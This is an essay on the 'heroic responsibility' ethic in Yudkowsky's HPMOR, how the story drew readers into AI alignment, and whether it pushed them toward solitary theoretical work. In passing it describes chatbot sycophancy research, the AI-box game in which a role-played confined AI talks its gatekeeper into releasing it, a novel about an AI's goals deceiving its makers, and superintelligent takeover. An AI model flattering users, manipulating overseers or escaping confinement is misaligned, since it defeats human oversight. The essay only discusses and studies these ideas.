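# Heroic responsibility in rationalist fiction and the researchers it drew into AI alignment

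## Background: the fiction, the research field and the claim

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who helped start the field now known as AI alignment. He posted it online in instalments between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015, and it runs to 122 chapters and about 660,000 words. In this version, an Oxford professor has raised Harry on science, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts determined to find out by experiment how magic works. He also lives by a principle that Yudkowsky named heroic responsibility, which holds that a person remains responsible for how things turn out even after doing their assigned part or telling a teacher.

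Many people who later worked on AI alignment say the story helped bring them into the field. A larger claim is that such fiction also shaped how its readers work, drawing them toward solitary theory, urgency and contrarian plans and away from empirical teamwork, and that this changed which problems the field took up.

### The story and its readers

HPMOR is the best-known example of rationalist fiction, a genre in which characters solve problems by explicit reasoning that the reader could follow or anticipate. On the *More Info* page of HPMOR's website, Yudkowsky wrote that the genre's hero should excel by thinking in patterns that readers can in principle adopt, not by being a born genius who produces gadgets from nowhere. So he meant readers to imitate at least the hero's way of thinking. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science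 journalist John Horgan asked him why he wrote fiction. Yudkowsky answered that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He said that diagrams can explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, but that to make someone feel what it is like to use the rule, he has to write a character who is using it.

Harry is partly a self-portrait of Yudkowsky. In a 2025 interview with Gretta (*HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*), Yudkowsky described Harry as himself at eighteen with the brakes off, and he counted this lack of restraint among Harry's flaws.

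The size of the story's readership is known only roughly. According to the entry *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on the fan-run wiki Fanlore, the story had drawn nearly 33,000 reviews on FanFiction.Net by early 2017, and volunteers had translated parts of it into fifteen languages. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the readership in the hundreds of thousands, in a passage listed under *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in an unofficial index of his blog. This is a rough estimate by an admirer of the story, but the number of reviews makes it believable.

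### From the story to LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI

Yudkowsky deliberately kept AI almost entirely out of the story. In an early discussion thread, also titled *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky explained that he had cut a mention of "friendly AI", his term at the time for safe and beneficial AI, from someone else's post because he felt strongly about not mixing the subject into the fiction. The news site 404 Media, in *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, nevertheless reported that he wrote the book explicitly as a recruiting tool. That seems too strong for the text itself, which he described in HPMOR's *Author’s Note, Ch. 99-101* (2013) as something he was writing for fun, but it fairly describes much of what he published alongside it.

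The most obvious place for a curious reader to go next was LessWrong, a group blog about human reasoning that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He also used the blog's name as his pen name. On the HPMOR site, he told readers who wanted to know everything Harry knows to read the Sequences, his long series of essays on LessWrong. The rationalist community consists of the people who gathered around LessWrong and its related blogs and meetups.

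Yudkowsky worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that he co-founded in 2000. It was known as the Singularity Institute until 2013 and was for many years the main home of theoretical alignment research. MIRI occasionally gave him several weeks of paid leave to write the story, according to HPMOR's *Author’s Note Ch. 97*. In the same note, from August 2013, he used the story's ethic to ask for donations. MIRI had raised $150,063 toward a $200,000 matching grant with one day to go, and he told readers, "Please do not assume that other people are taking care of this – act heroically!" That December he announced another matching offer to MIRI, of $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Near the end of the serial, in HPMOR's *Author’s Note 119*, he told readers that MIRI was looking for an executive. For a time he also released chapters sooner when donations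 to the institute passed a threshold. Fanlore documents this practice, along with the complaints of fans who thought the whole thing was bait.

The notes also advertised workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. 404 Media credits Yudkowsky, apparently by mistake. MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* calls CFAR a sister organisation. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists three short "minicamps" between May and July 2012, while CFAR was still taking shape. In a later question-and-answer session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, staff said that they did a lot of recruiting and education for alignment research but would not be happy doing only that.

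Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, shares people and funding with this community. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to EA, had given CFAR more than $3.5 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

All this makes it hard to isolate the story's influence. A reader might finish a chapter, follow a link to the Sequences, attend a workshop and end up talking to MIRI's staff, and any of those steps could have persuaded them.

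### Agent foundations and empirical alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. It began with the worry that, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises it in *Book Review*, a superhuman AI whose values differed from ours might wipe out humanity without malice, as a by-product of pursuing something else.

Researchers in *agent foundations* approach this through mathematics. They study what it means to reason, decide and hold goals, and hope their answers will apply to any AI. An early example concerns an AI that reasons about its own beliefs, as it might have to when deciding whether to trust a successor with a similar design. Let G be the sentence "this AI gives G a probability below one half", and suppose the AI always knows exactly what probabilities it assigns. The AI then contradicts itself whatever probability it gives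 G. If it gives G less than one half, it knows that G is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives G one half or more, it knows that G is false and should give it probability 0.

There is a way out, which is to let the AI know its own probabilities as precisely as you like but never exactly. Write $P(\varphi)$ for the probability that the AI gives a sentence $\varphi$. The requirement is then that

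$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

The AI can now give G a probability of exactly one half without contradiction, because it is certain that the probability is within any margin of one half, however small, but can't tell whether it is below one half. This work came out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and a year later Paul Christiano was still developing it under the name "probabilistic metamathematics", as MIRI's leaders explained in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The result is a theorem, which can be proved without an AI system.

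*Empirical alignment* researchers train, test or inspect real models. One problem they study is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. A team might ask a model a few thousand factual questions twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a wrong answer first, and count how often the model drops a right answer to agree with the user. Then they look for the cause, which is often training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. They change the training and count again. Researchers usually do this work in teams, partly because someone has to build the set of questions, someone else has to run the training, and the computing costs money.

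The two overlap. Christiano, for example, later helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, which is among the most empirical work in alignment.

### Three claims in one

The idea that HPMOR shaped alignment research combines three claims about who entered the field, how reading it affected them and which problems they ended up working on. Any of these could be true while the others were false, and each needs different evidence.

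**Selection** is the claim that the story attracted people who were already mathematical, ambitious and open to odd ideas, and who would have been much the same without it. Individual cases are easy to find. The blogger jefftk had read and liked Yudkowsky's essay on Bayes's theorem before he came across the story and read ten chapters on a sick day (jefftk 2010, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*).

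Recruiters also targeted particular readers. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012) that HPMOR was one of the institute's best tools for reaching young people in mathematics and computer science. He wanted to reach them young because he thought they would be more open to radical ideas, less tied to careers and better at inventing new mathematics. One of his plans was to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading departments. By 2013, according to Yudkowsky's HPMOR notes, a project was sending free paperbacks of chapters 1 to 17 to places like Stuyvesant High School in New York and the MIT campus. This targeting would put many mathematically gifted teenagers among the book's readers, whatever effect the book had on them.

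The evidence would favor selection if recruits had the relevant traits before they opened the book, or if people who gave up after a few chapters differed from those who finished. Recruits who lacked those traits beforehand would count against it. The evidence from CFAR is mixed. A staff member recalled in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA happening now* that its first workshops worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. By the end of 2013, however, CFAR was reporting satisfied participants who were new to the subject, including a police officer and a Spanish teacher.

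**Influence** is the claim that reading the book changed people's beliefs, plans or style of work. The best evidence would come from giving the book to some people and not others, at random, and checking years later what each group was doing. Without such an experiment, a record of someone's plans from before and after reading would help. If similar people who never read the book entered the field at the same rate and worked in the same way, that would count against the claim.

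The evidence for the story's influence is mostly testimony, which can understate or overstate it. Alexander describes MIT students who mention their advisor when he asks in public why they work on AI safety, and later admit in private that it was the fan fiction. If that is common, public accounts understate the story's influence. Other accounts may overstate it, because people like a good origin story and a novel makes a better one than gradually becoming interested through blog posts.

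Selection and influence can both apply to the same person. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, a novelist's essay on LessWrong, lists radicalising people who already agree among the ways fiction has changed opinion. On this view, opponents seldom read such books and seldom change their minds when they do. Someone who was mildly worried about AI at eighteen and changed careers after reading HPMOR would be an example of both selection and influence.

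**Allocation**, the claim about which problems researchers work on, is the hardest to establish. Suppose HPMOR brought fifty researchers into the field and each of them did what some other recruit would have done in the same job. The story would have mattered a great deal to those fifty people without changing the research agenda. Allocation would be supported if HPMOR readers chose different problems from colleagues with the same training who entered in the same years, or if the agenda shifted after the readers arrived.

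If the agenda was in place before the recruiting began, that would count against the claim, and Muehlhauser's post is evidence that it was. He explained that the institute was looking for mathematicians because much of the work on friendly AI required new mathematics. Even so, a steady supply of mathematicians could have prolonged or enlarged a theoretical agenda. Recruiting may also have influenced the choice of problems. Muehlhauser proposed writing up open problems that would appeal to mathematicians who did not think AI risk was important, and in *Mathematicians and mathletes* he asked top mathematicians and competition winners for advice on recruiting. If the institute chose problems partly to attract mathematicians, its recruits shaped the agenda before they arrived.

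Some people came to AI alignment for reasons unrelated to fiction, and they are the natural comparison for those whom fiction drew in. Aaronson had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 and kept his distance from the community. He credits his later change of mind partly to progress in machine learning and to papers on AI risk with problems he could imagine working on.

### Four traits that need not go together

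"Solitary", "urgent", "contrarian" and "theoretical" describe four different things about a researcher: whether they work alone, how soon they think the work has to be done, whether they disagree with most of their field, and whether they use proofs or experiments. The words are often used together, as though they described one type of person.

Researchers often develop theory together. The work on self-referring probabilities grew out of a workshop, and MIRI's week-long mathematical workshop in July 2013 was so tiring that Yudkowsky warned his HPMOR readers to expect gaps between chapters. But a student with a downloaded model and a rented processor can run a respectable experiment alone.

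Urgency doesn't imply working alone, either. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world, Yudkowsky imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where a very large team of researchers, with pay to match the top hedge funds, would collaborate in secret against an unknown deadline.

Some contrarian views are about policy rather than theory. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for stopping the development of superhuman AI. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, more mainstream safety organisations think this means rejecting valuable work in favour of policies that no one could carry out. Yet the reviewer finds that safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world. They disagree about what to do, which no theorem would settle.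 What counts as contrarian also depends on the date. In 2010 almost anyone working on alignment, including experimenters, was out of step with the rest of computer science.

Urgency can be a reason to avoid theoretical work. Foundational mathematics produces useful results slowly, if at all, and suits someone who expects to have decades. A person who expects to have five years may still choose it if they think they can learn nothing about later systems from experiments on present ones. Otherwise they have good reason to work on existing models, and a reader who finished HPMOR convinced that time was short might have joined a large laboratory for that reason.

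## What the stories teach about responsibility

### The conversation in chapter 75

Yudkowsky introduced heroic responsibility in chapter 75 of HPMOR, in an argument between two children. Hermione Granger, Harry's closest friend, has been leading a group of girls against older pupils who attack younger ones. She tells Harry that the responsible thing would have been to go to Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and let her take care of it. Harry replies that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do. Heroic responsibility, he says in the passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* entry, means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault."

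Harry then tells Hermione that following the school rules doesn't excuse her, and neither does someone else being in charge or having tried her best. Her job ends only when she has done whatever it takes to protect the other girls permanently.

Harry doesn't explain why anyone should think this way until chapter 90, after a troll has killed Hermione and McGonagall tries to talk him out of blaming himself. He compares responsibility to fault analysis, the engineer's search for what went wrong in a system. He says that blaming a part that won't behave differently next time is as pointless as blaming gravity after stepping off a cliff. Other people won't change what they do, he argues, so the only person it helps to blame is yourself.

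Taken together, the two conversations give an argument with four steps:

1. What matters is whether the thing gets done.
2. Handing it to someone else is one way of getting it done, and if they fail, you have failed.
3. Rules, rank and effort don't excuse failure.
4. The people in charge will probably fail, and won't learn from it.

The speech to Hermione contains only the first three. It doesn't imply that McGonagall would handle the bullies badly, and without that assumption the principle gives no reason to work alone. Suppose Hermione thinks McGonagall has a 70% chance of stopping the bullies if told, and an 85% chance if Hermione also comes back a week later to check, while the girls have a 40% chance by themselves. Someone who cares only about the outcome should tell McGonagall and come back to check. If McGonagall's chances were instead 10% and 20%, the same person, following the same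 principle, should leave her out of it. So the hero works alone because of a low opinion of everyone else, which is a factual belief that may be false.

The word "fault" has also caused trouble. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, written by the maker of an audio version of the story, quotes a Reddit user who thinks it doesn't really matter whose fault a thing is, and that responsibility refers to what you are willing to do about it. Yudkowsky had publicly praised the replies in that Reddit thread. The user's idea is gentler than the one Harry puts to Hermione, because a person can resolve to do everything possible about a problem without concluding that they are to blame when it goes badly. Harry repeatedly blames himself, and later critics of the principle have worried about readers who do the same.

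### How the plot treats a lone hero

Harry distrusts adults before he reaches Hogwarts. In chapter 6 McGonagall takes him shopping and limits how much gold he may withdraw from his vault. He wants a trunk that costs 108 Galleons and has 97 left, so he produces 11 more that he had secretly pocketed. He tells her that adults treat reasoning from a child as insolence, and that if he had anything really important to do, he couldn't trust her with it. She says nothing for almost a minute, reminds him that Hogwarts needs discipline, and agrees to buy the trunk. Harry reflects that his careful reasoning has never worked on anyone before. Yet by chapter 75 he shows little sign of thinking better of adults, even McGonagall.

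Harry is ambitious as well as distrustful, and says he prefers the phrase "world optimisation" to "world domination". His ambition and distrust make him easy to manipulate. Partway through the year Professor Quirrell, who teaches Defence Against the Dark Arts, persuades him to help break Bellatrix Black out of the wizard prison Azkaban, and Harry keeps the plan from everyone who might have stopped him. Quirrell turns out to be Voldemort, who murdered Harry's parents, and Bellatrix is one of Voldemort's most devoted followers.

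No character in HPMOR works alone more consistently than Quirrell, which makes it harder to read the story as a simple endorsement of the lone hero. He trusts no one, expects nothing of ordinary people and encourages Harry to share his contempt for them. Yudkowsky told Gretta that he conceived of Quirrell as an older, wiser and more evil version of Harry.

Hermione offers a different model. In *Chapter 71* of HPMOR, her group disagrees about how much danger to seek out. Lavender, one of the girls, says they should vote on it if they are really all friends and not Hermione's followers, as Quirrell thinks. Yudkowsky counts it as real heroism when Hermione runs toward an actual bullying and stops it without much thought, but not when she performs heroism to get out of Harry's shadow.

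People who defend HPMOR against the charge of glorifying solitary heroes tend to point to Chapter 93, set on the evening of Hermione's death. Earlier that day Harry had called for help in the Great Hall, and only the twins Fred and George Weasley had defied a threat of expulsion to fight the troll. Harry argues with himself in several voices named after the Hogwarts houses, and his Slytherin voice makes what it calls an experimental prediction that people can't be taught and will never help with anything important.

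McGonagall then tells the school that she is ashamed of having tried to stamp out her students' defiance when she should have been training their courage. She says she offered her resignation, but the headmaster, Albus Dumbledore, refused it. She gives each twin 200 points. Harry interrupts to say that others helped too. Susan Bones had tried to stun the gamekeeper, Hagrid, who was holding Harry back, and Ron Weasley had shot a spell at Neville Longbottom for the same reason. Harry also wants points for Neville, who had at least tried to do something, even if it was the wrong thing. Susan says there were more, and seven other children stand up. Harry's inner Hufflepuff voice then challenges his Slytherin voice's claim that nothing ever works.

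This scene is a fairly direct reply to Harry's argument in chapter 90 that blaming other people is useless because they don't change. Here McGonagall blames herself and changes, and Harry tells her that what he said to her was hurtful, hateful and wrong. She also limits her praise, telling the twins that wisdom does not lie in "flagrant and needless defiance of authority". Some readers felt that Yudkowsky had treated McGonagall unfairly. He told Gretta that he meant McGonagall to start out mainly concerned with keeping children under control and to come to see this as a flaw.

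In the same chapter, Harry gets a letter from his father. Harry has had his parents sent away for their safety and expects them to be furious. His father does tell him that what Harry did was unacceptable, but most of the letter is affectionate. He writes that having adults who can help matters more than keeping parents out of harm's way, and that Harry has no moral responsibility to protect any adult. This is a plain rebuttal of "it's always your fault", and Yudkowsky gives it to a character he clearly likes.

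Still, one can make too much of chapter 93. While Harry cries in McGonagall's arms, every part of his mind agrees that he will never accept Hermione's death. By the next morning he has hidden her body, without telling McGonagall, in the hope of bringing Hermione back. The school apologises to him for getting in his way, but it has still failed, and a reader could easily finish the chapter thinking that Harry had been right about the teachers all along.

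Taking the blame can also do harm. In HPMOR's *Chapter 91*, the Potions teacher, Severus Snape, visits Harry, who is guarding the body, and offers himself as a warning. Years of remorse over the death of Harry's mother haven't made Snape kind or, for much of that time, useful.

Chapter 113 ends with Harry naked, holding only his wand, in front of Voldemort and 36 of his armed followers. In a note to readers, Yudkowsky gave them 60 hours to find a way out, or the story would end early and sadly. He added that Harry had to succeed by his own efforts and that "The cavalry is not coming." This makes Harry a lone hero, although readers worked on the puzzle together in long discussion threads. Harry's solution is to kill the followers with a thread of transformed matter too thin to see. In the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015*, a reader recalled that in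 chapter 10 the Sorting Hat had caught Harry imagining all the wizards who believed in pure blood lined up for the guillotine, and had told Harry that he would do it if no one would ever know.

Shortly before this, Voldemort has forced Harry to take an Unbreakable Vow, a magical promise that its maker cannot break. Voldemort has heard a prophecy that Harry will destroy the world, and he wants to prevent it. The vow forbids Harry to risk the world's destruction. An exception applies only if he comes to believe that the vow itself would end the world and a friend to whom he has honestly explained the matter agrees. In practice the friend is Hermione, whom Voldemort has brought back to life for this purpose. The strictest limit on Harry's judgement therefore comes from his enemy, and it rules out the sort of gamble that a person who accepts no excuses might otherwise feel obliged to take.

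In chapter 119 of HPMOR, the day after the battle, Harry says that Voldemort could use him as a hostage because Harry had been stupid, and that Dumbledore gave himself up to save him. He then weighs the risks of trusting others against the risks of staying silent, and tells McGonagall and two other senior wizards, Alastor Moody and Amelia Bones, that he has turned Voldemort into the emerald on his ring. Moody immediately proposes putting alarms on the ring in case Harry's concentration lapses. The Harry of chapter 6 would have kept the secret, though even now he wants the public to believe that he wasn't at the battle.

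But the same chapter also contains the best evidence for the idea of a lone hero. In a letter he left behind, Dumbledore explains that he listened to every recorded prophecy and learned that the world was doomed. He found loopholes only in the prophecies about Harry, so he "gambled literally everything" on him. Harry inherits Dumbledore's wealth, wand and political office. In the story, everything does depend on one unusually clever boy, and a reader who suspects that everything depends on them will find encouragement here.

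Harry also recovers much of what he loses, which real people who act rashly and in secret seldom do. Hermione returns from the dead stronger than before, and Harry's enormous debt to the Malfoy family disappears. Dumbledore is trapped outside time, but he might still be rescued.

On balance, Yudkowsky criticizes Harry's contempt and secrecy more than his sense of responsibility. Harry learns to confide in people and to expect more of them, but he still feels responsible for the fate of the world, and nobody in the story makes a persuasive case that he shouldn't.

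The weight the later chapters deserve depends partly on how one reads the plot. Alexander Wales, another author of rationalist fiction, has criticised HPMOR for starting its main plot only late in the book. In the 2026 essay *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie About A Serial Killer*, WSCFriedman grants that the book has real flaws but thinks it has one plot, visible from nearly the beginning, in which Harry's growth and a conflict between worldviews belong together. If WSCFriedman is right, the plot is about the arrogance Harry shows in the early chapters, and Yudkowsky was preparing its correction from the start. If Wales is right, readers can spend most of the book enjoying a clever boy outwitting foolish adults, and could naturally take that as the point.

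### Experiment and insight

Whatever Harry teaches about working alone, he doesn't obviously teach people to prefer theory. He runs experiments from his first week at school. In HPMOR's *Chapter 17* he has a Time-Turner, a device that sends its owner back by up to six hours, and tries to use it as a computer. The task is to find the two three-digit primes whose product is 181,429. He expects to receive a piece of paper from his future self, and he has a rule for replying to it:

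- If the paper is blank, he will write "101 x 101" and send that back in time.
- If it has two numbers on it, he will multiply them. If the product is 181,429, he will send back the same two numbers.
- If the product is wrong, he will move to the next pair on his list and send that back.

The paper he sends has to be the paper he received, because they are the same piece of paper. If it had a wrong pair on it, he would send something different from what he received, which is a contradiction. The only history that fits the rule is one in which the paper already has the answer, 397 x 457, and no one has searched for it. With a longer list, the same trick would solve any problem whose answers are easy to check.

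Harry opens the paper and reads, in his own shaky handwriting, "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME". He is so frightened that he copies the message and sends it back, so this history is consistent too. The joke is that he thought about the mathematics but forgot to include himself. The scene is also a warning about trying powerful things alone in a basement.

In chapter 22 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry runs his next major experiments with Hermione. He appoints himself theorist and makes her "experimenter and test subject". He alters the instructions for various spells, and she casts them without knowing what he has changed. Harry expects the silly-sounding words to be arbitrary, but they matter, and for one spell even the relative lengths of the vowels do. Hermione's results refute his ideas one after another, which he finds irritating and she enjoys.

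A young reader who imitated these chapters would look for a partner, write down predictions and accept when those predictions failed. That is closer to empirical alignment than to agent foundations. But Harry's greatest successes come from changing how he understands something. Wizards believe that Transfiguration, the art of changing one thing into another, works only on whole objects. Harry keeps failing to transform part of an eraser until he manages to see it as physics describes it, with no sharp boundary between one object and the next. Nobody else at the school can do this, and he later uses it to kill Voldemort's followers. He learns to destroy Dementors, the creatures that guard Azkaban, in much the same way, by working out that they represent death.

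In both cases one person sees what generations of experts have missed, because he has a better theory. Harry learns from experiments that he is wrong, but his insights are what save his life. He also does less of the patient experimental work as the year goes on. Contributors to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, list his search for the underlying rules of magic as a plot line that Yudkowsky abandoned. So the text supports either style of research, but makes the solitary insight rather more glamorous.

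### Other stories

Yudkowsky wrote about heroes and rules before HPMOR. In his short story "The Sword of Good" (2009), a man from our world is told that he is a fantasy hero and must choose between good and evil. He and his companions kill orcs until he notices that he has accepted the labels without checking them, and that the supposed Lord of Dark is the one trying to end everybody's suffering. The moral is to judge by what happens to people and ignore the role you have been given, which is close to Harry's remark about the role of a responsible girl.

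"Three Worlds Collide", from the same year, is harsher. A human spaceship meets aliens who have the power to alter human nature and intend to use it out of kindness. In what Yudkowsky called the true ending, an officer whose oath bars him from taking command drugs the captain and takes over. The crew then destroy an inhabited star system so that the aliens can't reach the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky seems to approve of the officer's decision to break his oath.

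Not all rationalist fiction has a hero like this. Max Harms, who later became an alignment researcher, wrote *Crystal Society* (2016), whose narrator is one of several goals in a single AI's mind. The goals bargain with one another, form alliances and cheat. Readers could learn a lot from the novel about how a mind might deceive its makers, but they would have trouble finding a character to imitate.

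Keeping one's word is a central subject of "planecrash", a very long serial that Yudkowsky began with a co-author in 2021. The main character, Keltham, comes from a civilisation that teaches children that if you would break a promise once the stakes were high enough, nobody can rely on you when the stakes are high. The rule therefore matters most when breaking it looks most attractive. Yudkowsky had made a related argument as early as 2008, which makes it harder to read this theme as a correction of "Three Worlds Collide". His essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" argued that human brains are prone to invent noble excuses for seizing power, so people who seem to have found a good reason to break a moral rule should suspect their own reasoning. Keltham nonetheless becomes willing to destroy a universe unless its gods reform it.

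### Essays on attempting the impossible

Harry's refusal to accept "trying your best" as an excuse also comes from Yudkowsky's nonfiction. LessWrong's entry on heroic responsibility lists "Trying to Try", an essay from 1 October 2008 in which he warned that people who set out to try often aim only to be able to tell themselves that they tried. A week later he published "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!", using himself as the example.

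Yudkowsky played a game in which he took the part of an AI confined to a computer, and another person, the gatekeeper, decided whether to let it out. They communicated only by text, and the gatekeeper began the game determined to refuse. Yudkowsky won the first two games. He then played three more against people who had offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, won one and lost two, and stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has never published the conversations. He argued that he had done something that looked impossible to observers, without any special trick, by refusing to treat "impossible" as a reason to stop.

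Yudkowsky's three wins in five unpublished games are evidence of his determination, but weak evidence of anything else. The essay matters here because it presents as admirable one person succeeding by force of will, with no method he is willing to describe. Readers who finished HPMOR and went on to the Sequences, as Yudkowsky recommended, could read the essay within the same few weeks.

*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the fullest defence of trying such things without credentials. Yudkowsky wrote most of it in 2014 as an imaginary conversation, set in 2010, between himself and a sceptic called Pat Modesto. Pat finds him writing HPMOR in a park and fairly asks why he is writing Harry Potter fan fiction if he thinks the world is on fire. Yudkowsky's character answers that mental energy limits him far more than time does, and that the fiction uses very little of it. This answer is surprisingly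 relaxed for the author of Harry's speech. He also says that he is writing in his off hours, though Harry sees little value in the idea of off hours.

Pat also doubts that the story could become unusually successful, since most fan fiction doesn't and its author has no record as a novelist. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means estimating a project's chances from how similar projects have fared. Yudkowsky thinks Pat is really enforcing a rule about status. People feel you need a kind of licence to attempt something great, and they treat a plan to do so as a claim to a rank you haven't earned. He would rather ask whether he has the particular skills the project needs.

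He also objects to a way of making modest forecasts that he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The forecaster divides success into stages, gives each a cautious probability and multiplies. Suppose a project has six stages, and that each, given success in the ones before it, really has an 80% chance. The project as a whole then has a chance of

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26.$$

A forecaster who cautiously says 50% for each stage gets

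$$0.5^6 \approx 0.016,$$

which is about seventeen times too low, even though no single guess looked outrageous. The objection is sound as far as it goes. Someone who overrates each stage will make the opposite error by the same multiplication, though, and nothing in the arithmetic tells you which of the two you are.

The choice of example also favours Yudkowsky. By 2014 he and his readers knew that HPMOR had found a huge audience, so Pat spends the conversation predicting a failure that they know didn't happen. A fairer test would repeat the conversation with a hundred unknown authors who felt equally sure of their skills. The advice to try something if the potential benefit is large and failure would do little harm still holds up quite well despite this criticism. It applies more easily to fan fiction written in spare hours than to a research career, where a failed attempt may take ten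 years.

In these essays, Yudkowsky gives readers permission to disagree with experts and to start before anyone approves. His own example of someone who did so happens to be a theorist, but the permission applies equally to training models, since an amateur needs no more of a licence for that than for proving theorems.

### What readers took from it

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed from early on about what to take from his stories and essays, so the texts alone can't show what people learned from them. In HPMOR Podcast's *(68) Production Notes*, the podcast's maker considers whether the chapters about Hermione's group mean that everyone must be a hero or count as a failure, and decides that the message may be "be the best you can at what you are". Contributors to TV Tropes report that readers see Harry as anything from a paragon of goodness to something close to a villain, depending mostly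 on whether they share his philosophy and how much smugness they can tolerate. The front matter of the Czech edition, from archetypal.cz, includes a warning that not everything the hero does is a lesson in wisdom, presumably because some readers were inclined to think it was.

Some readers already held the principle before they read the story. The podcast's maker writes that his parents had taught him this idea of responsibility, and that it was one of the main reasons he began to doubt their religion, since God plainly didn't live up to it. Chapter 75 put into words something he had believed since childhood, as one would expect if the story appealed mainly to people who already agreed with it rather than changing its readers' views.

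What readers learned about responsibility also depended on when they read HPMOR and how far they got. Readers were already debating Harry's speech to Hermione in August 2012, but the vow that restrains him didn't appear until 2015. Anyone who changed careers because of HPMOR in between was responding to the demand for heroic responsibility before its main safeguard had been published. The free paperbacks given to pupils and students covered only chapters 1 to 17, which contain neither the speech nor the vow. Unless these readers read the rest online, they met a boy who distrusts his teachers, carries extra gold in case the adults have miscalculated, and does experiments by himself in the basement of a trunk.

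## Arguments for and against heroic responsibility

### The principle on a hospital ward

In 2014 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a new intensive-care nurse in Ottawa, asked on LessWrong, where she posted as Swimmer963, what Harry's speech to Hermione would require of someone in her job. She liked the principle but knew how little of a patient's treatment depends on any one person. She quoted Scott Alexander, then a junior doctor, on what happens when he notices an odd test result. A specialist tells him to order a scan without knowing how it works. A technician performs the scan with only a vague idea why, another specialist names a drug, a pharmacist sets the dose, and a nurse who knows none of this gives the drug to the patient, who gets better.

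A nurse in that system can't redo everyone else's work, so it is unclear how she should act on the thought that every bad outcome is her fault. Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that if average people adopted the principle, they would get in each other's way and 99% of them would quit within a year. She decided not to tell the good nurses on her unit about it, because she expected them to conclude that she had a low opinion of them, and to either ignore the principle or accept it and burn out. This bothered her, because she wanted rationality to help everyone. By then she had absorbed the principle herself, and she wrote that she would probably leave nursing.

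Some of the comments were harsher than the post. One reader argued that the principle works for Harry only because he is the hero of a novel and never has to work inside a large organisation. Another worried about accountability on a ward where everyone answers for everything. If Alice makes a mistake, Bob, Carol and Dan are also to blame for not noticing, so it becomes hard to correct anyone.

The longest exchange began with a commenter, RobinZ, who objected that the principle assumes nobody except the hero can do their job. RobinZ preferred subsidiarity, the idea that whoever is best placed to deal with a problem should deal with it, while people further away give support and step in only if that person can't cope. Under subsidiarity, a nurse who sees symptoms that don't fit the diagnosis would ask the doctor what she should expect to see if the diagnosis were right. With the school bullies,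 RobinZ would have had Harry tell McGonagall, watch what happened, and take the matter further if the bullying continued.

Defenders replied that this plan was an excellent example of the principle. Ordinary responsibility ends once Hermione has told McGonagall. By Harry's account, she can hand over the task but still has to care whether the bullying stops. One defender argued that after a failure, you can't say the other person should have got it right, only that you were wrong to trust them so much. Someone who thinks this way will still trust most people most of the time. The nurse doesn't grow her own wheat for bread, because that would take time away from her patients.

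The defenders are right about the wording of the speech, but their reading makes the principle hard to fault because it never calls for anything that would do harm. One of them wrote that if interrupting the hospital's routine would make things worse overall, your heroic responsibility is to keep quiet and watch other people make horrible mistakes. On this reading, the principle amounts to "do whatever works best", which gives a nurse little guidance during a shift.

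RobinZ wanted to judge heroic responsibility as advice, by its effect on people who hear it, and thought that someone told to "get the job done no matter what" will usually try to do it alone. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between a standard for judging actions and a procedure for choosing them. A standard can be correct even if people who use it to make decisions choose badly. The defenders had a good case for heroic responsibility as a standard, but RobinZ had a good case against it as a procedure. Its merits as a procedure matter more for understanding HPMOR's effect on its readers, who encountered the idea in a rousing speech by an eleven-year-old.

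The two sides came closest to agreeing over the child abuse scandal at Penn State University. In RobinZ's account, a man who had witnessed abuse reported it to his superiors and took no further action when little came of it. RobinZ accepted that heroic responsibility was meant for people in the man's position, but thought he lacked a sense of when an institution is likely to fail, for example because it is dealing with one of its own senior members. In RobinZ's view, any decent person who saw the system failing would feel responsible without being told.

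Yudkowsky added an example from his own life. His partner had seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes with dark winters, and ordinary light boxes were too weak to help her. She was spending the winter in Chile while he waited for 25 bright LED bulbs, which he planned to aim at her ceiling as an artificial sky. He wrote that huge numbers of people have the same condition, and he didn't see them trying either remedy. He doubted he would have tried them without his "strange concept of responsibility". Another commenter had mostly cured the same condition by painting a ceiling light blue, on the advice of a sleep researcher.

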